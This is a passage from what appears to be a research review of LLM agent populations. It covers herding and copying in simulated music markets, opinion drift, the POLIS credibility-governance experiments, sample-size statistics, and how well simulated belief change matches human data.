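The condition that shows counts but lists the songs in random order is therefore the cleaner test of whether agents follow one another. Hashemi and colleagues also suggest listing the least popular songs first. An agent that only favours the top of the list would then choose unpopular songs, while one that follows popularity would choose from the bottom.

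With ranked songs, the average divergence score across models was 1.19, which means that a typical recommendation went to a song with about 3.3 times (e^1.19) its independent share. For people, the ratio was roughly 1.3 to 1.4.

Multiplying unpredictability by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make two worlds match. With ranked songs, this share was about 70% for the eight non-reasoning models and 37% for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For two random halves of an independent world, it was about 7%.

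Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether later agents were following the earliest ones. They correlated each song's share among later agents with its share among the first 30, and separately correlated its share in the influence worlds with its independent share. The table shows results for people and seven of the 13 models, with each model's score on a general capability index.

| Population | Capability score | Match with independent shares, counts shown | Match with independent shares, ranked | Match with first 30 agents, counts shown | Match with first 30 agents, ranked |
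|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

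In the ranked worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices almost entirely determined later popularity. For all 13 models, except GPT-5 when counts were shown, these early choices predicted later popularity better than the independent world did. This is strong evidence of copying, because 30 agents would normally be a much noisier guide than the 1,440 in the independent world.

The human figure of 0.32 is harder to interpret because it comes from few downloads. People in that experiment averaged only 1.2 each, so the first 30 made about 35 downloads among 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Some of the gap between people and models in that column is therefore probably noise.

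The main pattern held under two changes to the set-up. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, so part of the herding came from limiting how many songs each agent could read. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the non-reasoning models slightly increased their divergence, from 1.62 to 1.75.

### Do more capable models herd less?

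With ranked songs, the correlation between a model's capability score and its divergence was −0.85. When counts were shown without ranking, it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance with 13 models. More capable models were also more predictable in both conditions. Reasoning models tend to have higher capability scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

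In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, larger models agreed more, the opposite of the trend in the song experiment. This may be partly because they read one another's reasons, while the agents in the song experiment saw only numbers.

AI companies have since released stronger models than those in the song experiment. The trend suggests that these models would herd less on this task, but they might still herd somewhat, since the newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested still conformed.

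### People corrected course more reliably than models

In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the ranking moved closer to the independent ranking between the first half and the second. When counts were shown, the average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77, with increases in all eight worlds. When songs were ranked, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66, with increases in seven of the eight. If the correlation in each world were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least seven of eight worlds 3.5% of the time.

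Van de Rijt also estimated the highest correlation that could be expected, using random samples from the second half of the independent worlds. These samples reached 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Self-correction was therefore almost complete in the first experiment but not in the ranked worlds.

Among the models, the change differed in direction from world to world and averaged close to zero when songs were ranked. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the model populations did not reliably correct themselves, though they might have in longer runs.

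However, a change near zero can mean either that a population has little to correct, like GPT-5 agents that stay close to their independent ranking throughout, or that it is not correcting itself, like Gemma agents that stay far from theirs. Reports of the change should therefore always include the correlation in each half.

Van de Rijt explains why people recover from an early lead for a worse option. The option can keep its lead only if the share of people who choose it is at least as large as the share they see has already chosen it. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of early choosers happened to pick it. If people weigh their own taste and the crowd's equally, 55% of the next group will choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the overall share falls to 75%, and even fewer of the following group will choose it.

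In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people matched the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone else gave it, and 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Errors can't sustain themselves at those rates, but Qwen2.5-7B, which almost always followed a unanimous wrong group in Qu and colleagues' test, comes close to the level at which they persist.

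As a harder test of human self-correction, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts partway through the Music Lab experiment in *Leading the Herd astray*, which had 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Yet van de Rijt found that the original top song was recovering. Among the later half of participants, it beat the song that had taken its place by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in another. In his own longer experiment, which offered seven choices between two options, the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually won every time.

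### What the comparison with people leaves open

People and models did different tasks. People listened to music, while agents read lyrics. People could sample as many songs as they liked, and the typical participant listened to one and downloaded none. Every agent had to pick four. The human experiment that showed counts without ranking also used a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues say the gap can't be attributed to the difference between people and models unless people do the same task as the agents.

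Each population also used a single model, whose preferences affected the baseline. In the independent worlds, concentration averaged 0.45 for models and 0.19 for people, on a scale where 0 means every song has the same share and values near 1 mean one song has nearly everything. Even without seeing counts, the agents concentrated their choices on a few songs, despite their varied personas. Mixing models might weaken the herding or just replace one set of shared preferences with another.

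There is no correct song to choose, so self-correction here means only that the agents return to what they prefer when they choose alone. If a model is already biased towards a false claim, moving back towards what its agents choose alone would make them less accurate.

### Drift without any influence

Populations can change their opinions even when left alone, and the independent world also shows this change. Nasim and Fay (2026) measured it for eight claims in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*. Thirty agents each wrote a short opinion, read the opinions of four others and rewrote their own, for 33 rounds. In some runs, campaign agents sent messages for or against the claim during the first 25 rounds. A separate model later scored every opinion from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance).

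Every campaign run had a matched run with the same network, personas and starting opinions but no campaign. In these matched runs, the average opinion changed by between −0.15 and +0.15, although the starting opinions were equally spread for every claim. It fell most for the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose most for the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. It changed least for contested claims, shifting slightly towards rejection.

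With both campaigns active, opinion on the MMR claim fell by about 0.37. This drift accounted for about 0.15 of that, or two fifths, and would have happened without any campaign. In the runs without a campaign, the variance of opinions also fell for every claim, by 29% to 45%. A researcher who saw only the campaign runs could have attributed all of that convergence to the campaigns.

Subtracting the drift does not correct for agents that argue against the side they were assigned. On the MMR claim, 97% of the messages from the agent told to promote it argued that it was false, so both sides of the contest campaigned against the claim. On child mortality, the agent told to argue against vaccination argued for it in 58% of its messages, and opinion rose by 0.21 more than in the matched runs. A researcher who did not read the messages might conclude that hostile campaigns backfire.

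Nasim and Fay's agents still read one another in the runs without a campaign, so their drift could come from conversation or from the model's own knowledge. Chuang and colleagues' silent control is the better baseline for a study of governance rules because it removes all contact between agents. In POLIS, that control would also need fixed resources.

### Using the measures for true and false claims

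Suppose 60% of agents support the true claim at the end of runs without influence. The share rises to 90% under one rule and falls to 20% under another. The divergence is 0.23 for the first rule and 0.33 for the second, so a helpful rule can score almost as badly as a harmful one. When the truth is known, the designer should report the change in the true claim's share, here +30 and −40 percentage points, and measure self-correction as the change in that share between the two halves of a run.

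The average can mislead too. If a third rule leads to 90% in four runs and 20% in the other four, the average of 55% makes the rule seem to have had little effect. Its unpredictability is 0.40, because 16 of the 28 pairs of runs differ by 70 points. The designer should therefore publish every run's result.

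## What the comparison of four rules found and what it shows

POLIS populations that started with a 70% majority for the false line of research recovered strongly under only one of the four rules, Credibility Governance. He and colleagues averaged the ten runs of each condition. They report the results in graphs and prose but do not give final support shares, so the ranking of the rules is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

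### How the populations behaved

Under Credibility Governance, support for the true line climbed steadily until a large majority backed it. With no shared signal, that support rose slowly. Under the upvote and stake rules, the early majority grew and the population moved away from the truth.

A second experiment added a burst of misinformation partway through the run. Populations under Credibility Governance recovered fastest and ended with the highest support for the true line. The paper doesn't describe the content or strength of the burst. Some of the final gap may have existed before the burst, so it is fairer to compare how much of its lost support each population regained.

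He and colleagues explain the recovery by a shift of influence to "truth-aligned agents", whose votes strengthen the true line's social signal, which in turn speeds its progress. All three quantities rose under Credibility Governance, while under the stake rule influence did not shift to these agents in the same way. The last link follows directly from the equations, because a line with more support receives more resources and so progresses faster.

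The first link depends on who counts as truth-aligned. If the label covers everyone who currently backs the true line, that group's influence grows whenever support grows, even if all votes count equally. If it covers only the thirty agents who backed it at the start, their weights must have changed, but the printed credibility updates change weights by only about 1%. Stated confidence could have a larger effect on influence. If those thirty stated 0.9 and the other seventy stated 0.5, the thirty would hold 44% of the influence.

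To find out which parts of the rule mattered, He and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Change to Credibility Governance | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| No credibility updates | Much weaker movement towards the true line |
| No penalty on poorly backed surges | More cascades and lower final support |
| No early-supporter bonus | Slower escape from the false majority |
| Reward for progress instead of growing support | Much weaker learning and the least stable runs |

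The last result is surprising, since progress seems closer to the truth than popularity. He and colleagues attribute it to noise and delay in the progress figures. Another possible reason is that, as under the stake rule, supporters of the false line collect the reward whenever that line progresses. The size of the reward also changes, since a line in its fast phase gains about 1 unit of progress per round, while the social signal moved by 0.04 in the earlier worked example. Unless the researchers retuned the learning rate, credibility would change roughly 25 times as fast.

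### Noise and manipulation

Credibility Governance had its largest advantage at intermediate levels of noise. At extreme levels, accuracy under every rule fell towards chance, and He and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of the method. They also warn that if the public signal stays systematically wrong, the method can give credibility to the wrong agents and slow the recovery.

The simulation's noise setting controls both the random error in the progress figures and the leak from the social signal. This leak favours the majority under upvotes but has little effect under Credibility Governance. Some of Credibility Governance's advantage at intermediate noise may therefore come from cleaner evidence. Varying the random error alone would test this.

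In the manipulation tests, some agents tried to distort the outcome. Credibility Governance lost less accuracy than upvotes or stakes across several kinds of attack, and it withstood a larger share of attackers before failing. He and colleagues also mapped the combinations of noise and attacker share at which the population succeeds at least half the time. Credibility Governance succeeded over a larger region than the stake rule, the only other rule they mapped. They have not tested attackers who first build up credibility by behaving honestly, or groups who coordinate through side payments.

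### Four measures of how a population fails

Average support can hide very different failures, so He and colleagues define four further measures.

**Early lock-in** is the share of runs in which the false line reaches a threshold within a set number of rounds and the true line ends below that threshold. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the number of rounds, and the choice of threshold can change which runs count. An 80% threshold, for example, would exclude a run in which the false line peaks at 78% and ends at 75%, even though the population is still wrong. It would also include a run in which the false line reaches 82% in round four but the population largely recovers, with the true line finishing at 79%.

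**Path dependence** is the variance of the true line's final support across runs that differ only in the noise agents see. As with the unpredictability measure from the song experiments, a rule that fails equally in every run gets a perfect score. The variance can also rise when outcomes improve. Suppose every run ends with either 20% or 90% support for the true line. If a new rule raises the share of runs ending at 90% from a fifth to a half, the variance rises from 0.078 to 0.123.

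**Correction lag** is the number of rounds between the public evidence turning in favour of the true line and support for that line crossing a threshold. He and colleagues say the count can equivalently start when the true line's social signal overtakes the false line's, but the two starting points can differ. Suppose support rises from 30% by five points a round and the threshold is 70%. Under Credibility Governance the true line's signal leads from round one, so the lag counted from that lead is seven rounds. Under upvotes the signal leads only once the line has a majority, in round five, so the lag is three. Counting from the signal's lead therefore puts Credibility Governance at a disadvantage, and its shorter reported lag is more impressive if they counted that way. Leaving out runs that never reach the threshold would make a rule that usually fails look better than it is.

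**Influence concentration** is the sum of the squared influence weights, averaged over the rounds. Its inverse is the effective sample size. A hundred agents with equal influence would score 0.01. If the ten stubborn agents held half the influence, the score would be 0.028, the same as for 36 agents with equal influence.

At intermediate noise levels, Credibility Governance reduced early lock-in, path dependence and correction lag. The paper defines influence concentration but reports no result for it. This result would be especially useful because a score that stayed at 0.01 would mean that influence had barely moved.

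### Could the population recover without learning anything?

All ten of the very stubborn agents in POLIS back the true line. He and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that the rule achieves "sustained support for correct minority viewpoints", but these ten would keep backing the true line under any rule. The earlier copying example showed that they could even win over the other agents without any evidence. Whether they do may depend on how clearly the rule shows agents the majority view.

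De Marzo and colleagues extended their conformity equation to include stubborn agents. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, all backing claim A, and let m be the balance of opinion among the ordinary agents. The balance that everyone sees is

M = (m + z)/(1 + z),

and the ordinary agents settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. As before, β is their conformity and h their prior bias. In POLIS z is 10/90, and M starts at −0.4.

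The table shows the results of applying this equation to the POLIS starting population, with no evidence and no prior bias. The calculation is original to this reference and assumes a large population in which all agents update at once.

| Conformity β | Final support for the true line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 94% |
| 2 | 15% |

At a conformity of 2, the majority grows. At 1.5, the ten stubborn agents slowly reduce it, and the true line passes 50% around round 14. If a vote count provoked strong conformity and a display of recent changes provoked less, identical populations could therefore move in opposite directions.

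A slight prior bias would have a similar effect. At a conformity of 2, a bias towards quantum physics that just cancels a 55% majority is enough to move the population to the true line. Dhayalkar likewise identifies a model's update bias and the fraction of agents that never change their beliefs as predictors of what a population ends up believing.

Agents under Credibility Governance see changes in support, so an equation about visible majorities fits them only loosely. The equation does show that recovery alone is not evidence of learning. Determining whether POLIS populations learned requires the other experiments.

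### What the authors' checks rule out

The strongest evidence against this explanation is the run without credibility updates. That run kept the stubborn agents and the display of recent changes, yet the population moved much less towards the truth. Something about the updates seems to matter, although they are too small under the printed formulas to explain the difference.

The same run is evidence that confidence is not the whole explanation, because votes are still multiplied by confidence when credibility is switched off. The stake rule also uses confidence, and it did badly. Confidence could still have helped when combined with credibility.

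The populations also appear to have responded to the progress figures. Recovery was faster when the true line had a larger advantage in baseline speed, and accuracy fell when the figures became very noisy. If the stubborn agents had won regardless of the evidence, neither change should have mattered much.

A narrower rival explanation remains: evidence persuades the ordinary agents, but the credibility scores mainly amplify the influence of the ten that never switch. The mirror-image population described earlier would test this. Another useful control would give both lines the same speed and ceiling, so that neither is better. If the population still settles on quantum physics, the cause must be those ten agents or the model's prior bias.

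The paper also reports tests of Credibility Governance with 30%, 50% and 70% of agents supporting the true line at the start. The population moved towards the truth in all three cases, and faster when more agents started there. The rule therefore doesn't simply amplify whichever side starts ahead, though the stubborn agents were on the true side each time. The paper reports no such tests for the other rules, so it's unclear whether Credibility Governance would still outperform upvotes if more agents supported the true line at the start.

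Populations of 300 agents recovered faster and more smoothly than populations of 100 or 50, which makes a lucky result in one small group less likely. He and colleagues explain that randomness in individual replies averages out in a larger population. This is plausible, but a prior bias or a misleading figure that all agents share does not average out.

The researchers gave every rule the same search effort and chose settings by the same criterion, so they did not tune their own rule, Credibility Governance, and neglect the others. An equal search can still help Credibility Governance more than upvotes, which have almost no settings to adjust. The researchers also added noise and delays to the stake rule to make it realistic, which may explain part of its poor performance.

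Tuning can exaggerate a result as well. Suppose ten settings each have a true average of 60% support, and each measured average has a standard error of 9 points. The highest measured average will typically be about 74%. Reporting only new runs with the chosen settings removes this bias, but the paper doesn't say whether the reported runs were new.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that the checks a simulation needs depend on whether it is used to support an exploratory finding, a claim about a mechanism or a claim about policy. The POLIS results support the exploratory finding that Credibility Governance outperformed three alternatives in one artificial society. The claim that it did so by finding reliable agents is about a mechanism, and it remains unsettled because the stubborn core was one-sided.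 Advice to real platforms would be a claim about policy and would need the strongest checks. He and colleagues propose replaying the rule on records from forecasting, peer review and forums, but have not yet done so.

### Why a hundred agents are not a hundred observations

Suppose that under one rule, eight runs of 100 agents each end with 90% support for the true line and two end with 20%, for an average of 76%. Treating the 1,000 final votes as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points, while treating each of the ten runs as one observation gives 21 points.

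The difference arises because all hundred agents in a run react to the same history. The intraclass correlation, which measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between runs, is 0.43. The 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for correlated voters.

Conversation can create such dependence even on subjects the agents never discuss. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model private briefings and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies took a short personality test before and after. Their scores changed by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the briefings but never talked. Part of this difference came from the extra writing, since copies that wrote alone for just as long also changed. The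 intraclass correlation reached 0.13, which means the eight agents counted as about four independent ones. At the same correlation, a hundred agents would count as about seven.

He and colleagues average over runs, which is the right unit. Their problem is how few there are.

### How many runs are enough

Eight successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be much lower or higher. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions:

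| Successful runs | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

Even a large difference between two rules can be due to chance when each has only a few runs. If one rule succeeds in eight of ten runs and another in three of ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher needs about 40 runs per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 50%, and about 290 per rule if the true rates are 80% and 70%.

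The boundary in the manipulation tests is especially uncertain because it lies where about half the runs succeed. If each point on the map is based on ten runs, five successes are compatible with a true success rate between 24% and 76%.

Average support can be more precise than a count of successes. If final support varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, ten runs estimate the average to within about 7 points. But when some runs recover and others lock in, the average doesn't show the split. The graphs by He and colleagues would be easier to judge if they showed all ten runs as separate lines.

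Ten runs are still more than many simulations have had. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, found that most of the studies it covered relied on a single model run. More recent studies have often used thirty runs per condition, as did Ye and colleagues and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which treats the variation between runs as part of the result. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used 200 runs per condition in its search for the smallest stubborn minority that overturns a convention half the time. The same search in POLIS, starting with no stubborn agents, would show how much Credibility Governance depends on them.

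Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a stopping rule instead of a fixed number of runs. The researcher starts with at least 30 runs, divides the variance of each outcome by its mean, and adds runs until that figure barely changes for a set number of runs in a row. They distrust p-values for simulations because, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. This is less of a danger when one run takes 3,000 calls to a language model. However, each new run affects the estimated variance less than the one before, so the figure will eventually settle whether or not the comparison between two governance rules is precise enough to be useful.

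Repeating a simulation measures only the variation caused by what changes between runs. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions in groups of agents become more alike, tested 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed. Some of these shared populations and networks, so the paper claims only that its results are consistent across the combinations it tested. Similarly, a thousand more runs of the original POLIS set-up would still have all ten stubborn agents on the true side. With a budget of 240,000 calls, running Credibility Governance and upvotes 20 times each in the original population and 20 times each in its mirror image would be more informative than running each rule 40 times in the original alone.

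## Checking simulated belief change against people

Suppose a forum's managers want to use a simulation to predict whether hiding vote counts would help users reject false claims. They would want the agents to resemble the users in what they believe at the start, how they revise a belief after reading other people's posts, and what whole groups end up believing. But agents could reproduce the forum as it is today and still react differently from people when the counts are hidden. The simulation therefore also has to get the effect of changing the rule right, which is what the managers care about and the hardest match to check.

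A researcher who studies AI agents in their own right needs none of these checks, because people aren't the population in question.

### Starting beliefs

Designers often build an agent, called a digital twin, by describing a real person to the model and letting it infer what that person believes. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* tested twins of 341 people from an earlier experiment on political beliefs. In each of that experiment's three rounds, participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Each twin had its person's demographic details and scores on five personality traits.

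For 10 of the 12 models, the twins' ratings were distributed significantly differently from the people's. People averaged about 2.25. The six reasoning models averaged between 0.86 and 1.88, perhaps partly because they recognised false statements. The other six averaged between 2.06 and 3.10. The models were even worse at matching individuals, and the best model's ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating.

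Richer descriptions may help. The same paper cites a study in which agents built from long interviews with 1,000 people reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. However, few designers have such interviews. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports on a new study in which digital twins still failed to replicate individuals' views.

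Agents can also hold roughly the right beliefs for the wrong reasons. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys, two American and one South Korean. Each profile covered demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people with whom the respondent discussed things. The models then stated how far this person would believe various false claims and how willing the person would be to share them. The simulated answers followed the broad distribution of the real ones and correlated moderately with them, but the relationships between answers were far too tidy:

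| Survey | Correlation of belief with sharing, people | Correlation of belief with sharing, models | Variation in belief that profiles explain, people | Variation in belief that profiles explain, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Some of this gap comes from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before calculating these figures, which removes noise that remains in a single person's answer. Agents built from one model would probably be less predictable than the table suggests, though averaging is unlikely to explain a rise from 7% to 83%.

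Because agents' sharing is tightly linked to their beliefs, a simulation may overstate how much fact-checking reduces sharing. If agents share only what they believe, a rule that corrects their beliefs will seem to stop nearly all sharing. But people also share claims to amuse their friends or to show which side they are on.

The models also made almost no use of the information about personal networks. Removing it from the profiles barely changed how well they predicted the simulated answers, but clearly weakened their predictions of people's answers. Describing an agent's friends in its persona may therefore do little to influence the agent. The result is less relevant to simulations in which the friends are also agents, because they can influence the agent through their messages.

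### How one person changes their mind

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, isolated a single round of a typical forum simulation. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers then gave six models the same comments, along with each person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, and asked the models to predict that person's new stance.

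| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama's agents showed a statistically significant average difference from people. This is encouraging, but the test detects only errors that lean one way on average. GPT-5 mini had the second-largest errors but the smallest average difference, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Errors on different topics also partly cancelled, so a simulation of a single topic could have a larger bias than the table shows. GPT-5.2 (p = 0.017) would have failed at the usual threshold, but it passed because the researchers used a stricter one to account for testing six models. This correction is standard for avoiding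 false positives, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because a significant difference counts as a failure.

All six models differed from people in other comparisons. Their final stances were distributed differently, usually with too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The agents changed their stance more often than people did but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments had practically no correlation with those of the people they were imitating. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to prefer the same comments whatever persona it had. A forum simulation that promotes the comments agents find convincing may therefore promote different ones than a human audience would.

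The wording of the question also affected how much some models' agents changed their views. After reading the comments, Gemini's agents lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement was that everyone should receive a universal basic income, but by only 0.05 when it was that there should be no such income. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. A designer can guard against this by using both wordings equally often.

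All six models failed when they had to guess the person's starting stance from the profile before updating it. In tests that gave three of the models the real starting stances, removing demographics and personality from the persona had no consistent effect on accuracy. These traits also barely predicted how people changed their minds in this experiment, so they offered little for a model to use. They might matter more for topics closer to a person's identity, which Pohl and colleagues deliberately avoided.

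The Reddit comments came without vote counts, so this experiment tested how agents respond to arguments. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* is closer to a test of conformity, because people and twins saw several others' ratings and reasons before answering again. It correlates each change in rating with the gap between the starting rating and the peers' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and the highest was 0.55.

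A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that peers influence agents more strongly than they influence people. If people and agents moved equally far towards their peers on average, but people's changes were more erratic, the correlation would still be lower for people. The twins also started from their own guesses instead of people's real ratings, so the gaps between their ratings and their peers' were different. But the twins changed their ratings more than people on average, and Pohl and colleagues also found that agents changed their stance more often, so it seems safe to expect agents to be too easily swayed.

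In the last stage, participants chose whom to follow. The twins chose peers similar to those people chose. For seven of the nine models tested, however, the twins chose peers whose beliefs were further from their own starting beliefs than people did. A simulation that lets agents choose their contacts may therefore produce more mixed networks than people would form.

### Small errors over many rounds

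From the second round of a simulation onwards, agents start from stances that the model produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may therefore compound, a problem they call simulation drift.

Suppose 40% of people and 40% of agents start with strong views. In each round, a tenth of the people who still hold strong views soften them, and a fifth of the agents who hold them do the same. After one round, 36% of people and 32% of agents still have strong views, a difference that a small study would miss. After ten rounds, 14% of people and 4% of agents still have them.

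A small bias in one direction also adds up over a run. Pohl and colleagues measured opinion on a scale from −2 to 2. Judging by the published p-values, their test would usually miss a bias of 0.05 points per round, which is enough to move the average opinion by 1.5 points in 30 rounds.

Pohl and colleagues ran only one round, so drift is a prediction from their results, not an observation. Errors can also fade, for example if fresh evidence keeps pulling agents back. The failure with guessed starting stances doesn't prove that the models update less well from unrealistic positions. An agent that starts with the wrong stance will usually end with the wrong one, even if it changes its mind exactly as a person would. Comparing the sizes of the changes, instead of the final stances, would help separate errors in updating from errors in the starting stances.

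### Groups that learn, and forums that look familiar

An experiment by Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) is a good test of group outcomes. They asked 1,120 Republicans and Democrats factual questions with a partisan slant, such as the unemployment rate when Barack Obama left office. Participants gave an estimate, saw the average estimate of others from their own party, and could revise it twice. Both parties' average estimates moved closer to the truth.

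Chuang, Suresh and colleagues repeated this in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023) with groups of 35 agents, each of which saw the average answer of four others. In the best condition, which used GPT-3.5 and detailed personas, seeing these averages reduced the groups' average error by 7.6% of the true value, compared with 33.2% for people. When the agents reasoned step by step before answering, the reduction fell to 1.1%, too small to distinguish from noise. Vicuna-33B, an open model of the time, showed no clear improvement in any condition.

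The agents reproduced the direction of the human result and part of its mechanism. Every agent had four contacts, so if they had all simply averaged what they saw, as in DeGroot's model, the group's mean would have stayed the same. The mean can improve if those with the most accurate first estimates revise them least. Groups of agents improved only on questions where this happened, as Becker and colleagues' explanation predicts.

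Chuang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on people's answers to four of the questions and tested it on the other four. Before training, exchange made the agents slightly less accurate on the test questions. After training, exchange reduced their error by 14.1%, close to the 12.2% reduction for people. But 30% of the trained agents' answers were unrealistic, compared with 9% of people's. The researchers had to leave out the agents' unrealistic answers, which included negative unemployment rates.

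These results showed early on that a group of agents can improve by exchanging estimates, though usually by much less than people do. The models are long out of date, and newer ones may already know the answers. A repeat would also need a control in which agents answer three times without contact. The experiment used only one way of sharing estimates, so it can't show whether agents would respond to a different sharing rule the way people do.

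*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* made a broader comparison, with a whole forum. It simulated a month on the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit, 30 times and compared the results with 30 real months:

| Average per month | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Threads started | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Core members, as a share of the largest connected group | 20% | 5% |
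| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The simulated and real forums had similar numbers of users and threads, within the margins of error. This agreement partly reflects the simulation's settings, because the researchers had set the rates at which agents joined, left and posted using other months from the same forum. The simulated network had a core and a periphery, like the real one, but its core was too large and too loosely connected. In a typical real month, the best-connected 1% of users held 20% of all connections, compared with 7% in the simulation. A simulation that gives these users too small a share of connections could underestimate how far a few prominent users can mislead everyone else.

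The toxicity scores also show how an average can hide errors. Across all posts and comments, average toxicity was 0.14 in the simulation and 0.12 on the forum. But the simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic than the real ones.

This study didn't measure what anyone believed, and it left changes to the forum's feed for future work. It therefore supports using such agents to generate plausible activity, but provides no evidence that their beliefs would change as users' do.

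Realistic conversation is even weaker evidence that simulated beliefs change as people's do. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), people saw a real Reddit discussion beside one written by a language model. They mistook the model's for the real one 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But they were judging the text, and a group of agents can write like people while converging on a claim much faster than people would. Some of the participants who were best at spotting the model said that its characters agreed with one another too much.

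### Predicting what a change will do

Comparing two governance rules means estimating a treatment effect, the average difference that a change makes to an outcome. The best evidence that language models can predict such effects in people is in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how different Americans would answer in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

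The predicted and measured effects were strongly correlated, and the model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. It also did well on experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so its accuracy didn't come only from results it had been trained on. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. In a separate set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

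The model systematically overestimated the size of effects, an error that doesn't necessarily lower a correlation. If three messages really change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points and the model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect. These predictions would correctly identify the best message, but they could mislead someone deciding whether it is worth its cost.

When agents in a group exaggerate human responses, the kind of outcome can change as well as its size. In the earlier conformity equation, a population can get trapped only if conformity β is above 1. If people have a β of 0.8 and agents respond twice as strongly, the agents' β is 1.6, so only the simulated population can get trapped. The survey experiments couldn't show this because their participants answered alone and didn't influence one another.

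Comparisons of rules also depend on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, the effect of showing vote counts depends on whether the majority is right. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A simulation might therefore predict the average effect of showing vote counts correctly but be wrong about when to hide them.

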